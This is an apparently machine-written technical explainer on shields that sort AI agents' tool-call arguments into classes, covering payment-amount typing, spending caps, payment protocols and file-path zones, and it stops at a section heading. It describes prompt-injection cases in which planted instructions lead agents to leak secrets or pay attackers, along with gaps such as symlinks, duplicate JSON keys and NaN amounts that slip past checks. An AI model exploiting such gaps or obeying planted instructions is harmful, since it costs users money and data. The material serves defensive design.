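# Sorting AI agents' tool-call arguments into classes by parsing and typing

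## Tool calls, shields and argument classes

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that read files, query databases, fetch web pages or move money. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call. The call names one tool and gives the arguments that tool needs, such as a path for a file reader or a payee and an amount for a payment service. Surrounding software runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes another call or a final answer. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models learn unfamiliar tools, describes the loop in these terms, and *HyperTool* (2026) represents it as a trace that grows by one action and one observation per step.

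An agent's list of tools is short and fixed, but an argument such as a path or a shell command can be almost any string. Whether a call is safe usually depends on its arguments. For example, the same file reader can open a README or a password file.

The example used throughout is an agent with five tools: `read_file` takes a path, `fetch_url` a web address, `run_sql` a database statement, `pay` a payee and an amount, and `bash` a shell command. Its one rule is that it must not fetch anything external after reading a secret file. The rule is needed because a fetch can also send data, as text in the address. An agent that has read a password and then fetches a page outside the company may send the password to whoever runs that page, by mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in something the agent read.

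Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives an early version of this rule, a machine with two states, "no file read" and "file read", which rejects any message sent after a file has been read. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind system that monitors agents working in a terminal, lists "preventing network access after reading a sensitive file" among the guarantees it aims to prove. In both cases, the rule approximates the real goal, which is to keep secrets from leaking. Schneider showed that a monitor can't enforce that goal exactly, because whether information flowed in one run depends on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor has access only to the current run. The rule therefore forbids some harmless behaviour, such as checking the weather after opening a secret file. It also allows some harmful behaviour,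 such as sending secret text in a payment reference, because it does not cover `pay`.

### The shield as a table

A shield is a component that lists the actions an agent may take in each abstract state and blocks the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Its method computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a coarse model of the environment, and aims to forbid an action only where it could endanger safety. This advance computation lets the shield account for later dangers. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must forbid acceleration in states where nothing has yet gone wrong.

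Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, carry this over to language-model agents. The natural state of such an agent is its whole transcript, which has no length limit. They replace it with the answers to a few yes/no questions about the situation, such as whether the agent holds write permission. Those answers form the abstract state s, and there are finitely many of them. The shield is then a function D that maps each s to a set D(s) of permitted actions. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and is always in the set. (They also derive a certified bound on the probability of harm from logs, a matter for the section on dangerous differences inside one class.)

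One such shield was tested in a simulated file system with seven controllers, six of them configurations of small open-weights models. Each controller ran 150 episodes, some of them under attack from instructions hidden in a file. Without the shield, the worst controller ended 84.7% of its episodes unsafely. With it, none of the seven ended any episode unsafely. This is good evidence for the table but not for any method of classifying arguments, because the models answered with only a tool name and no component had to classify a path or command.

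The list of actions must be finite partly because of storage. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute a risk for every pair of state and action before the agent starts and store the results in a table to consult at run time, which would have to be infinite if the list of actions were.

Computing a shield also requires finiteness. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states and compares all the available actions at each state. If there are finitely many actions, it can find the worst one, but an infinite set may have no worst action, only a sequence that keeps getting worse. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on finiteness at this step of its proof. The same problem arises for states. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) note that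 safety strategies over infinite state spaces are not effectively computable in general. The usual remedy is to divide the space into finitely many cells and compute over those.

Tool calls break the finiteness requirement once their arguments count as part of the action. Ray (2026) states formally in *What Can Be Enforced?* that finitely many action types combined with unbounded data give an infinite alphabet of actions. Ray keeps the infinite alphabet and uses a more powerful machine that can store data values and keep a counter for each recipient. It can enforce a daily payment cap per recipient without listing the recipients beforehand. But if a rule language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide in general whether a given set of rules ever forbids anything. Ray makes the question decidable by restricting the language so that counters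 can only grow and can't be compared with each other.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course. Its shield plays a finite game whose moves are tools without their arguments, and a separate constraint solver checks the arguments. Argument classes are a third option, and the simplest at run time. They make the alphabet finite before it reaches the shield.

### From calls to classes

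Let X be the set of all tool calls the agent could write, and let C be a finite list of classes. The abstraction map α assigns every call x in X to exactly one class α(x) in C. A program called the checker computes α before the call runs. In the other direction, γ(c) is the set of all concrete calls in class c:

γ(c) = { x in X : α(x) = c }

The letters α and γ come from program verification. Graf and Saidi, in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, use α to map a set of concrete program states to an abstract state, and γ to recover the concrete states that an abstract state represents. Here, α maps one call at a time. Because each call gets exactly one class, the sets γ(c) never overlap and together cover X.

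Baheri and Wei allow for this step by letting an action in their catalogue be a tool name refined by "safety-relevant argument classes". If the outcome of a call depends on something the class leaves out, they require the abstract state to record it. *SecureGARD* (2026) maps a tool and its arguments to a richer record of action class, effects, parameter roles and context, because differently named tools often do the same thing. In the running example, a `bash` command can download a page just as `fetch_url` does, and the rule should treat the two alike.

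The shield receives only the class, so it must give the same answer for every call in γ(c). This leads to the soundness condition:

**Class c may be in D(s) only if every call in γ(c) is safe in state s.**

The abstract state s stands for many transcripts, and a call is "safe in state s" only if it is safe after every one of them. If even one member of a class would be harmful after one of these transcripts, that is enough to bar the whole class.

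Brorholt and colleagues divide a space into cells and use one symbol for the cells that lie wholly inside a given set and another for the cells that overlap it at all. Their cells contain physical states, such as positions and speeds, but the same notation works for classes of tool-call arguments. The shield may permit a class that lies wholly inside the safe set and must refuse one that overlaps the unsafe set, and every non-empty class meets exactly one of these conditions.

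The same paper shows how badly a poor partition can do. In its example, a point circles the origin, with a round obstacle in the middle, so any point that starts clear of the obstacle stays clear forever. A square grid with cells one unit wide is laid over the plane. Cells that touch the obstacle are marked unsafe, then any cell containing a point that moves into an unsafe cell is marked too, until every cell is unsafe. With angle and radius as coordinates, a coarse grid suffices, because the radius never changes and the cell boundaries follow the point's circular motion. Similarly, sorting file paths by length or extension could produce hundreds of classes and still leave secret files mixed with ordinary ones in most of them, while sorting by directory can separate them with three.

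### Classes from yes/no questions

The standard way to build such a partition is predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saidi introduced in 1997. It uses k predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about a call. Calls with the same k answers share a class, so there are at most 2^k classes.

There may be fewer classes than the maximum, because some combinations of answers cannot occur. In *Predicate Abstraction*, a university lecture, Vojnar, Šimáček and Konečný take two variables x and y that can each be 0, 1 or 2, and ask whether x = y, whether x < y, and whether y = 2. Three questions allow eight combinations of answers, but three of these are impossible (x cannot both equal y and be smaller than it, for instance), which leaves five classes for the nine pairs of values. If x and y become 64-bit integers, a sixth class becomes possible, because x can now be larger than y when y = 2, but the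 maximum is still eight. A shield needs a limit like this, which depends on the number of questions and not on the number of values.

In the running example, suppose the operator keeps a workspace directory free of secrets and stores most secrets in a separate directory. Two yes-or-no questions then classify a path: is it in the workspace, and is it in the secrets directory? No path is in both, so the classes are workspace, secret and elsewhere. Web addresses need only one question, whether the host belongs to the company, which gives the classes internal and external. It helps to keep the number of questions small, because ten about one argument could yield 1,024 classes, each needing a decision in every state.

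All this assumes that the checker can answer the questions. Schneider requires the predicates in a security automaton to be total and computable, meaning they return true or false for every possible input. A checker cannot always do this with real arguments, because an address may be malformed or a shell command may work out its target only while it runs. If the checker cannot tell whether a path lies in the secrets directory, recording "no" would be a guess, and a wrong guess could expose the secrets.

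The map therefore needs one more class, unclassified, for every call that the checker cannot read with certainty. With k predicates, the maximum number of classes becomes 2^k + 1. The shield either blocks unclassified calls or escalates them by asking a person whether to allow them. Giving this class its own row in the table also determines what happens in cases the checker's programmers did not foresee. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on how the surrounding software handles errors.

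A path is classed as elsewhere if the checker read it successfully and found that it lies outside both directories, and as unclassified if the checker could not determine its location.

A designer can sometimes use partial knowledge. Graf and Saidi's abstract states may leave out a predicate that their theorem prover could not settle, so k predicates give up to 3^k + 1 states instead of 2^k. A shield could likewise have a class for fetches whose host is unknown, though this would make its table longer. The shield could soundly permit that class as long as the agent has read no secret, because the rule then allows both internal and external fetches.

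### The running example as a state table

The rule needs only two abstract states. In the *clean* state, the agent has read no secret file. In the *exposed* state, it has or may have read one.

| Action class | In state clean | In state exposed |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file`, workspace | permit, stay clean | permit |
| `read_file`, secret | permit, go to exposed | permit |
| `read_file`, elsewhere | permit, go to exposed | permit |
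| `fetch_url`, internal | permit, stay clean | permit |
| `fetch_url`, external | permit, stay clean | **block** |
| `pay`, well-formed | permit, stay clean | permit |
| unclassified | block or escalate | block or escalate |
| HALT | permit, end | permit, end |

Of the ten entries for the path and URL classes, only one is a block. The elsewhere row covers files outside the two directories. Most are harmless, but one might be a private key in somebody's home directory. Reading it breaks no rule, so the shield can permit the call. But the next state has to be right for every file in the class, so the shield must treat the agent as having seen a secret. Vojnar and colleagues call this a "may" abstraction, in which the model includes any transition that some member of a class could cause. An agent that opens a harmless system file therefore cannot make external fetches for the rest of the task.

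`pay` has only one class because the rule doesn't concern payments. Limits on amounts would need separate rules and classes. `run_sql` and `bash` have no rows yet. Some database servers let a statement read a file, and a shell command can do nearly anything, so both tools belong under unclassified until the checker can identify harmless calls. If a person approves such a call, the shield should still move to exposed unless that person can also confirm that the call read no secret.

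In a short example run, the agent reads a workspace file, fetches a page of public documentation, reads a database password from the secrets directory, and fetches the same documentation page again. The shield permits the first fetch and blocks the second, although the two calls are identical character for character. In a similar example from Sistla and colleagues' paper, the monitor permits an upload, then denies the identical command after a sensitive file has been copied over the one being uploaded. Unlike the two-state table, their system keeps a sensitivity label for each file, so it can still permit uploads of unrelated public files.

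### Why permission needs more evidence than refusal

If the checker can only narrow a call down to several possible readings, let R(x) be the set of classes those readings lead to. The shield permits the call in state s only if every class in R(x) is in D(s), so one class outside D(s) is enough for it to refuse. For example, if an address might point to an internal or an external host and the agent is in state exposed, the shield can refuse without determining which reading is correct.

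A checker can therefore refuse a call that matches a list of dangerous patterns, because a match shows that the call has a dangerous reading. But the list may be incomplete, so before permitting a call the checker has to establish what the call will do, even if nothing on the list matches.

Wrongly allowing a call can also do more harm than wrongly refusing one, since a refusal wastes time but a permitted call may delete a database that nobody can restore. Ray gives this a formal basis by pointing out that a blocked call has no external effect, so blocking never turns a compliant run into a violation. This holds for rules that prohibit actions but not for rules that require them, such as Ray's example that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because blocking the confirmation would break that rule.

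Even when refusing a call is safe, it can keep an agent from completing its task. A shield that permits only HALT satisfies any prohibition but is useless, as Baheri and Wei say. In a less extreme case, Ray reran an agent for 949 episodes behind a strict gate. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate stopped 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. That gate relied on a language model's judgement rather than a table of classes, but a table that left most calls unclassified would presumably reduce task success in a similar way.

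A cautious system can do considerably better. When a command reads one file and then writes another, Sistla and colleagues' monitor assumes that the contents flowed from the first to the second, even if they did not. On two sets of coding tasks, it blocked every attack whose actions it could trace and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The monitor runs each command in a disposable sandbox and classifies the observed effects, so these results show that a cautious system can raise few false alarms when its observations are good. A checker that has only the text of a call has less information to work with.

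What the shield does after refusing a call also matters. In Baheri and Wei's test, it blocked the forbidden call and asked the model again, stopping only at the fourth refusal in a row. One 3-billion-parameter model finished 38.7% of its tasks with this shield and 3.3% without one. The model had been changing permissions before asking for confirmation, and the block made it go back and ask.

### Two ways a classification fails

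Return to the table and suppose that the agent asks for a path that looks like a workspace file, while the file system, following a link, opens a file in the secrets directory. The checker answers "workspace" and the shield stays in clean. Ten steps later the agent fetches an external page and the shield permits it. Every entry in the table is correct, and the rule is broken all the same, because the checker put one call in the wrong class. The correct class depends on what the interpreter, the program that carries out the call, will actually do. The checker has to predict this from the text and whatever else it can inspect. (One common cause, parser disagreement, in which the two programs derive different structures from the same text, has a section of its own.)

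Now suppose the checker reads every call correctly, but the designer didn't distinguish internal hosts from external ones, so all fetches share one class. That class is too coarse for the rule because, in state exposed, it mixes calls the rule allows with calls it forbids. The soundness condition then requires the shield to refuse every fetch, including those for internal pages. If the designer permits the class anyway, secrets can leak.

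Anand and colleagues describe both outcomes of coarseness. In their travel-booking example, the rules prohibit flights on routes under 500 km. If the shield ignored which route a distance check referred to, one result under 500 km would make it block flights on every route. They also found that the evaluator of an existing benchmark, SOP-Bench, accepts some incorrect runs because it does not check the relevant arguments.

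The two failures need different repairs, and a mixed class is easier to notice than a misread path. A designer can find a mixed class by checking the table for any class with two members that need different answers, and can repair it by refinement, which means splitting the class. Studying the table does not reveal a misread path, and splitting classes does not correct one. Splitting can even make the problem worse, because each split adds a question that the checker must answer correctly about text an attacker may have written.

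## Typed values and payment amounts

In the running example, `pay` has had a single class so far. Suppose the operator now adds a spending rule. The agent may make payments of up to 100 US dollars on its own, needs a person's approval for larger payments up to 500 dollars, and may never make a payment above 500. To apply this rule, the checker must turn the amount in the call into a number and compare it with the two limits. An amount has much simpler syntax than a web address or a shell command, so payments show the whole procedure with little parsing. Most errors concern the type of the value, meaning the kind of number and its unit.

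### From text to class

Models usually write arguments in JSON, a text format for structured data. A payment of 20 dollars might look like this:

```json
{"payee": "acct_supplier", "amount": "20.00", "currency": "USD"}
```

The checker takes the call through six steps:

1. Decode the JSON into an object with named fields. Reject text that is not valid JSON or that names a field twice.
2. Validate the object against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a call must have. Here the schema requires exactly these three fields, an amount made of digits with an optional decimal part, and the currency USD.
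3. Convert the amount to a typed value, in this case the whole number 2,000 with the unit "US cents".
4. Reduce the call to canonical form. The amounts 20, 20.0 and 20.00 have already become equal, but if the supplier has several names, the checker must replace them with one account ID.
5. Classify the call by comparing the whole number with the limits.
6. Pass on that same value. The payment service receives the account ID and the 2,000 cents, and never the original text.

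A call that fails at any step goes to unclassified.

Conversion has to come before comparison. Compared as text, 1000 comes before 500, because text comparison goes character by character and 1 comes before 5. The last step is there to prevent a second reading. If the payment service received the original text, it would decode it again, perhaps with different software, and could arrive at a different amount. (The section on executing only what was checked covers harder cases, such as files that change after the check.)

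### What a schema guarantees

Step 2 usually uses JSON Schema. An object passes only if every required field is present, each field has the stated type, and each value fits any range, pattern or list of choices the schema gives. Extra fields pass unless the schema's author forbids them. They are a risk when the payment service processes a field that the checker doesn't recognize. For example, a call with an acceptable amount could also include a tip.

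A validator works on the decoded object, so it can't detect anything the decoder dropped or changed. JSON Schema also can't do arithmetic across fields. It can limit a price to 100 and a quantity to 50, but it can't limit their product, so an order can still total 5,000. A schema can't look anything up either, so later checks have to establish whether the account belongs to a real supplier and how much the agent has already spent today.

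### Errors that change the amount

Many programs store numbers as binary floating point, which can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In that format, 19.99 times 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, and a program that drops the fraction gets 1,998 cents. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so a running total can stay just below a limit that the spending has reached. Using decimal arithmetic or counting in whole cents avoids both errors. The amount in the example call is text so that no decoder can turn it into a binary number before the checker reads it.

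The common 64-bit version of this format represents every whole number up to 2^53, about nine quadrillion, but skips some above that, so 9,007,199,254,740,993 becomes 9,007,199,254,740,992. According to RFC 8259, the internet standard for JSON, programs that use this format can rely on exact agreement only for integers below 2^53. In cents, that is about 90 trillion dollars, more than any agent will spend. But the cryptocurrency ether has 10^18 units to the coin, so the exact range ends below a hundredth of a coin. The crypto exchange Coinbase defines amounts in its spending controls as non-negative whole numbers of the smallest unit and also accepts them as text. Long account numbers need the same care, because rounding can change one person's number into another's.

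Floating point also has a value called NaN, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero. JSON has no way to write it, but some decoders accept the word. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that blocks amounts greater than 100 lets NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports finding and correcting this mistake in an early prototype of ScopeGate, a gate for tool calls. The corrected check permits an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling. This excludes NaN and the infinities, which can arise from valid JSON when a number is too large for floating point.

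Negative amounts fail this test too. A payment of −50 passes any check that tests only whether the amount is at most 100, and if the checker adds it to a running total, it allows another 50 dollars of real spending. Booleans need a separate test. In Python, *true* counts as the integer 1, so a payment of "true" can pass as one dollar or one cent. ScopeGate explicitly rejects booleans.

A JSON object can also contain the same field twice, for example with an amount of 20 and then an amount of 2,000. RFC 8259 recommends unique names and warns that the outcome is otherwise unpredictable. Many decoders keep the last value, while others report an error or return both. If the checker keeps 20 and the payment service keeps 2,000, the checker puts the payment in the wrong band. Schema validation usually can't catch the duplicate because decoding has already removed one of the values, so the decoder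 has to reject the call.

A missing field can be as misleading as a repeated one. If a call gives no currency, the checker might assume dollars while the payment service uses the account's own currency. JSON Schema has a keyword for default values, but validators don't have to fill them in. It is safer to require every field that affects the class, or to fill in the default before classifying and send the completed call to the payment service.

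Payment systems give missing fields different meanings. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in September 2025, a missing execution date means immediate payment and a missing minimum means no minimum, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. In Coinbase's controls, a per-payment cap that names an asset leaves payments in every other asset uncapped, while a cap that names no asset limits the raw number of units in every payment, whatever the asset. The second kind is hard to use sensibly, because a million units is one dollar of the stablecoin USDC but a trillionth of an ether.

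Ordinary currencies have a milder form of the same problem. The ISO 4217 standard gives the US dollar two decimal places, the yen none and the Kuwaiti dinar three. An amount of 10,000 in the smallest unit is therefore 100 dollars, 10,000 yen or 10 dinars. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page gives the example of 100, which means $1.00 or ¥100 depending on the currency. A checker that divides every amount by 100 will misread yen and dinars, so each currency needs its own conversion and bands.

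The AP2 specification is unclear about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50, and a complete sample further down uses 20,000 for a limit of 200 dollars. AP2's budget field has the type "number", no stated unit, and the example 1000.00. The sample payment is 19,900 cents. A program that compared this figure with a budget of 1,000 dollars stored as 1,000 would refuse the 199-dollar purchase. If the budget were in cents and the payment in dollars, the program would allow spending up to a hundred times the budget.

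### Amount bands

Once the amount is a whole number of cents, the bands are simple to define:

| Class | Amount in US cents | Shield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| small | 1 to 10,000 | permit |
| large | 10,001 to 50,000 | escalate |
| over | 50,001 or more | block |
| unclassified | no reliable amount | block or escalate |

Amounts are whole numbers of cents, so none falls between 10,000 and 10,001, and each positive amount belongs to exactly one band. Zero has no band because a zero-cent transfer can still carry a message in its payment reference. The band edges match the limits in the rule. If the small band ran up to 12,000 cents, it would be a mixed class, and the shield would have to refer every payment in it to a person, even a payment of one dollar.

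Five calls show how the procedure works at the edges:

| Amount in the call | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100.00 USD | small | 10,000 cents, the top of the band |
| 100.01 USD | large | 10,001 cents |
| 600.00 USD | over | 60,000 cents |
| 100.005 USD | unclassified | conversion fails, since dollars have no half cents |
| 600 JPY | unclassified | validation fails, since the operator has set no bands for yen |

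The checker rejects 100.005 dollars instead of rounding it because the payment service might round either way, and the payment would be small if rounded down but large if rounded up. The yen payment is worth only a few dollars and is probably harmless. An operator who expects such payments can add bands for yen.

### Limits on total spending

The shield permits ten payments of 99 dollars because each one falls into the small band, even though together they come to 990 dollars. A limit per call can't prevent this, so the operator adds another rule that limits the agent's total spending to 500 dollars a day.

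The abstract state must now include how much the agent has spent so far. It records only that a small payment is at most 100 dollars, so to be safe the shield must count each one as the full 100. The state then needs only six levels of spending, from 0 to 500 dollars in steps of 100. Real spending can never exceed the counted total, so the limit holds. However, the agent can make only five small payments a day, whatever their size, even though 25 payments of 20 dollars would fit under the limit.

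Narrower bands reduce the waste. Suppose the operator divides both the small band and the daily total into equal steps and charges each payment at the top of its step. Each payment is then overcharged by less than one step, but the table grows quickly:

| Step in dollars | Payment classes | Spending levels | Table entries | Payments of $20 per day | Payments of $21 per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
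| 100 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 26 | 130 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 | 100 | 501 | 50,100 | 25 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 50,001 | 500,010,000 | 25 | 23 |

With steps of 20 dollars, a payment of 20 is counted exactly, but a payment of 21 counts as 40 toward the total. Steps of one dollar are nearly exact and need about 50,000 entries, which a computer can store easily. Tracking the total to the cent takes half a billion entries and permits no more of these payments. The number of entries doubles in each case if the state also records whether the agent has read a secret.

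The alternative is to keep the exact total in a ledger outside the table. The checker reads the ledger and classifies each payment by whether it would bring the day's total above 500 dollars. Two classes are then enough, and all 25 payments of 20 dollars go through. Ray's monitor, with its counter for each recipient, works in a similar way. But because the table no longer represents how much money is left, the shield can't plan ahead, for example by reserving money for a hotel bill due in the evening. This doesn't matter for a spending cap alone, since the shield can always refuse a payment that would exceed the cap.

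Two payments made at the same moment may each fit under the limit when the checker reads the ledger, yet exceed it together. For this reason, the payments company Dakota tells developers to treat its figure for the remaining budget as advisory. The system should therefore check the total and update it in a single operation. The total should also include fees. Dakota, for example, checks a payment of 100 with a developer fee of 10 as 110.

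The total an agent can spend also depends on whether payees share a limit. If a limit of 500 dollars applies to each payee separately, an agent with three payees can spend 1,500. According to Dakota's documentation, confusing shared and per-payee caps is the most common reason an authorisation allows more than its author intended. If a daily limit of 500 dollars resets at midnight, an agent can spend 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. Coinbase prevents this by using a rolling window. It also requires every cumulative cap to specify an asset, because units of different assets can't be added up.

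### Typed limits in agent-payment standards

Payment companies have begun to build such limits into the payment itself, so a payment processor can refuse an excessive charge even if the agent's own checker has misread it.

AP2 does this with mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations. For purchases made while the user is away, an "open" mandate sets the conditions and a "closed" one authorises a specific transaction within them. The conditions can include a range for the amount, a list of allowed payees, a total budget, and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The verifier checks the budget by the ledger method, using the exact total. It adds the requested amount to everything already spent under the mandate and compares the sum with the maximum. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* covers version 0.2 and leaves further standardisation to the FIDO Alliance, an authentication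 industry body.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, is simpler. Its payment token has a maximum amount in whole minor units, a currency, an expiry time, and a single merchant and checkout session. Each token can currently be used only once, so it needs no running total, but it doesn't limit how much an agent spends across several tokens. Stripe's own tokens also record usage. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a single record containing the seller, the maximum amount and the amount captured so far.

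Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026, draft version 0.1) separates conditions that a machine enforces from descriptions that only provide context. The enforced conditions include limits on the amount, payee and merchant, while the descriptions include a product's brand, colour and size. If a user asks for a blue tennis racket under 300 dollars, the machine therefore enforces the price limit but not the colour.

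### Valid amounts and unauthorised payees

A payment of 20 dollars to a supplier has the same type and falls into the same band as a payment of 20 dollars to a thief. The checker therefore also needs to check the payee, such as by testing whether the account is on the operator's approved list. Combining three bands with the two possible results gives six classes of payment, and the shield can permit small payments to approved accounts while refusing or escalating the rest.

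Common software for building agents leaves this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic examined public versions of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked argument values against a policy before running a call. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a LangChain agent issued a well-formed call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it.

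ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, refused the identical call. It applies these checks in order:

1. Scope: the policy must list the tool.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument, such as an account, must have a value on its approved list.
3. Money: the amount must be a finite number from zero up to the tool's ceiling.
4. Idempotency: a call that needs one must come with a unique key, which lets the payment service recognise a retry and avoid paying twice.
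5. Default: ScopeGate permits the call if it has passed everything, and refuses it if any check has failed or caused an error.

A call must pass every check, so the order of the checks affects only the reason given for a refusal. It matters more that the lists and ceilings come from the operator and never from a model's output. An attacker who controls what the model reads can change the account in a call, but not the list that ScopeGate compares it with.

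Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 hand-written bad calls, including some with altered spellings, wrong types or odd amounts, and ScopeGate permitted none of them. In a second test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. Its other calls were nine malformed ones and two harmless ones that ScopeGate permitted. A payment agent built on the model Latam-GPT attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused every one.

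These results are good, but the test was small, and the same person wrote the gate and the 48 bad calls. ScopeGate also refused none of ten harmless calls, but with so few, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about a quarter. The published algorithm keeps no running total, so ten payments of 99 dollars to an approved account would pass a ceiling of 100 as long as each had an idempotency key. The ceiling is also a number with no currency attached, so an operator who works in several currencies would have to restrict the currency argument as well.

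### Compiling a written policy into checks

A gate like ScopeGate enforces lists and limits that somebody has to write. Many companies already have them in prose documents, with rules such as "money may only be sent to known recipients". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns such a document into a gate for tool calls.

NOMOS works in four passes. It splits the policy into clauses, has a language model propose rules for each clause, checks the proposals mechanically, and writes out the remaining rules. Each rule lists the tools it covers and a condition from a fixed vocabulary. The language model proposes rules five times, and a majority vote decides which to keep. The running gate uses no language model and takes about three microseconds per decision.

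The mechanical checks catch rules that cannot work by comparing each rule with the tools' schemas, much as a validator compares a call with its schema. For example, one clause required the agent to authenticate a customer before doing anything else, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two that perform it. Other rules read an argument that their tool doesn't have. Of 79 proposed rules for an airline, the checks repaired or rejected 29, and NOMOS kept ten after merging duplicates. Of 53 proposed rules for a retailer, the checks repaired or rejected seven, and NOMOS kept five. In a separate experiment without any checks, eight of 14 airline rules and three of five retail rules could never have worked.

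A rule that checks a missing argument can wrongly block a call or wrongly allow it. If the rule requires a condition, the gate blocks the call because it can't confirm the condition. If the rule forbids a condition, the gate finds no violation and allows the call. In a simulated Slack workspace, one version of the rules checked for an argument called `recipient` in tools that had no such argument. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, each time because one of these rules had no effect. Once the rules checked the right arguments, no attack succeeded, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks involve channels or links that the user never named.

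Mechanical checks don't show whether a rule matches the meaning of the policy clause it came from. One telecom policy required agents to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that did the opposite, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent running without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

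They then measured the finished gates on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Separate hand-written rules determined which calls broke the policy. Among calls that changed data, the gates reduced violations from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline's rate without the gate drops to 36.8% if a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes. With the gate, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed 47.6% of its tasks, up from 39.2%. That gain, measured on single attempts, could be chance, but the agent did become significantly better at succeeding two, three or four times in a row. The retail agent's success rate hardly changed.

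The test closest to the `pay` example uses the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads. The banking part has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one, and NOMOS compiled it into three rules. One restricts payments to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's history. The others cover passwords and unrequested changes, and none of the three checks the payment amount.

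Attacks succeeded in 134 of 288 trials without the gate and in none with it, although the agent still tried to carry out the attacker's call in 122 of the trials with the gate. One attack split a large sum into three payments of $10,000, and the gate refused the first because the recipient was unknown. Another hid private data in the subject line of a zero-dollar transfer and failed for the same reason. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8% with the gate, but with only 16 different tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

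The gate did not stop payments to recipients already in the account's history. In eight of the 288 trials, the planted instructions led the agent to pay one of them. When Yu and colleagues tried a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 trials and cost 41,250 dollars. Almost all of that came from one task in which the user had only asked a question and the agent sent four payments of 10,000 dollars each. Yu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a rule that ties each payment to a request for that payment. A limit on the amount would also have stopped these four payments, because each is over 500 dollars and the shield would have blocked it under the bands above.

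## File paths sorted by directory

To classify a path, the checker needs information from the operating system as well as the text of the call, because the file that a path leads to depends on what is on the disk when a program opens it.

In the running example, reading any file in the elsewhere class moves the agent to the exposed state, even if the file is only the manual for an installed program. To avoid this, the operator adds a fourth class of path, system, and writes down which directory belongs to which zone:

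| Directory | Zone |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project` | workspace |
| `/home/ana/secrets` | secret |
| `/usr` | system |
| `/usr/local/etc` | secret |
| anything else | elsewhere |

The operator has confirmed that `/usr` contains no secrets outside `/usr/local/etc`, where some programs keep passwords. The shield can therefore allow reads in the system zone and stay in the clean state.

### From path to zone

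The checker assigns a zone in six steps:

1. Fix the base directory. A relative path such as `notes.txt` starts from the current directory of the program that opens it, which may differ from the checker's own.
2. Expand shorthand. A shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory, but the operating system treats it as an ordinary character. The checker should expand it only if the tool does.
3. Normalise the text by removing repeated slashes and any `.` component, which stands for the current directory.
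4. Resolve links. Walk the path one component at a time, replacing each link with its target and each `..` with the parent of the directory reached so far.
5. Compare the result with each zone's directory, component by component.
6. Assign the most specific zone that matches, or elsewhere if none does.

If any step fails, for example because two links point at each other, the call goes to unclassified.

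Suppose the agent asks for `../../../usr/local/etc/mail.conf` from the workspace, and no links are involved. The three `..` components lead up to the root of the disk, so the path resolves to `/usr/local/etc/mail.conf`. This matches both `/usr` and `/usr/local/etc`. The longer match is more specific, so the file is classed as secret.

Step 5 must compare whole path components, the parts between slashes, rather than raw text. The path `/home/ana/project-keys/id` starts with the text `/home/ana/project`, so a raw-text prefix test would put it in the workspace. Comparing components keeps it out because the third components, `project-keys` and `project`, differ. *SkillZip Pro* (2026), which describes a way to compress the instruction files that agents load, also requires a prefix of whole path components.

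The zone directories need resolving too. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`, so a zone written as `/etc` would never match a resolved path. This is why a rule that denies reads in `/etc` also covers `/private/etc` in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Why text alone does not settle the class

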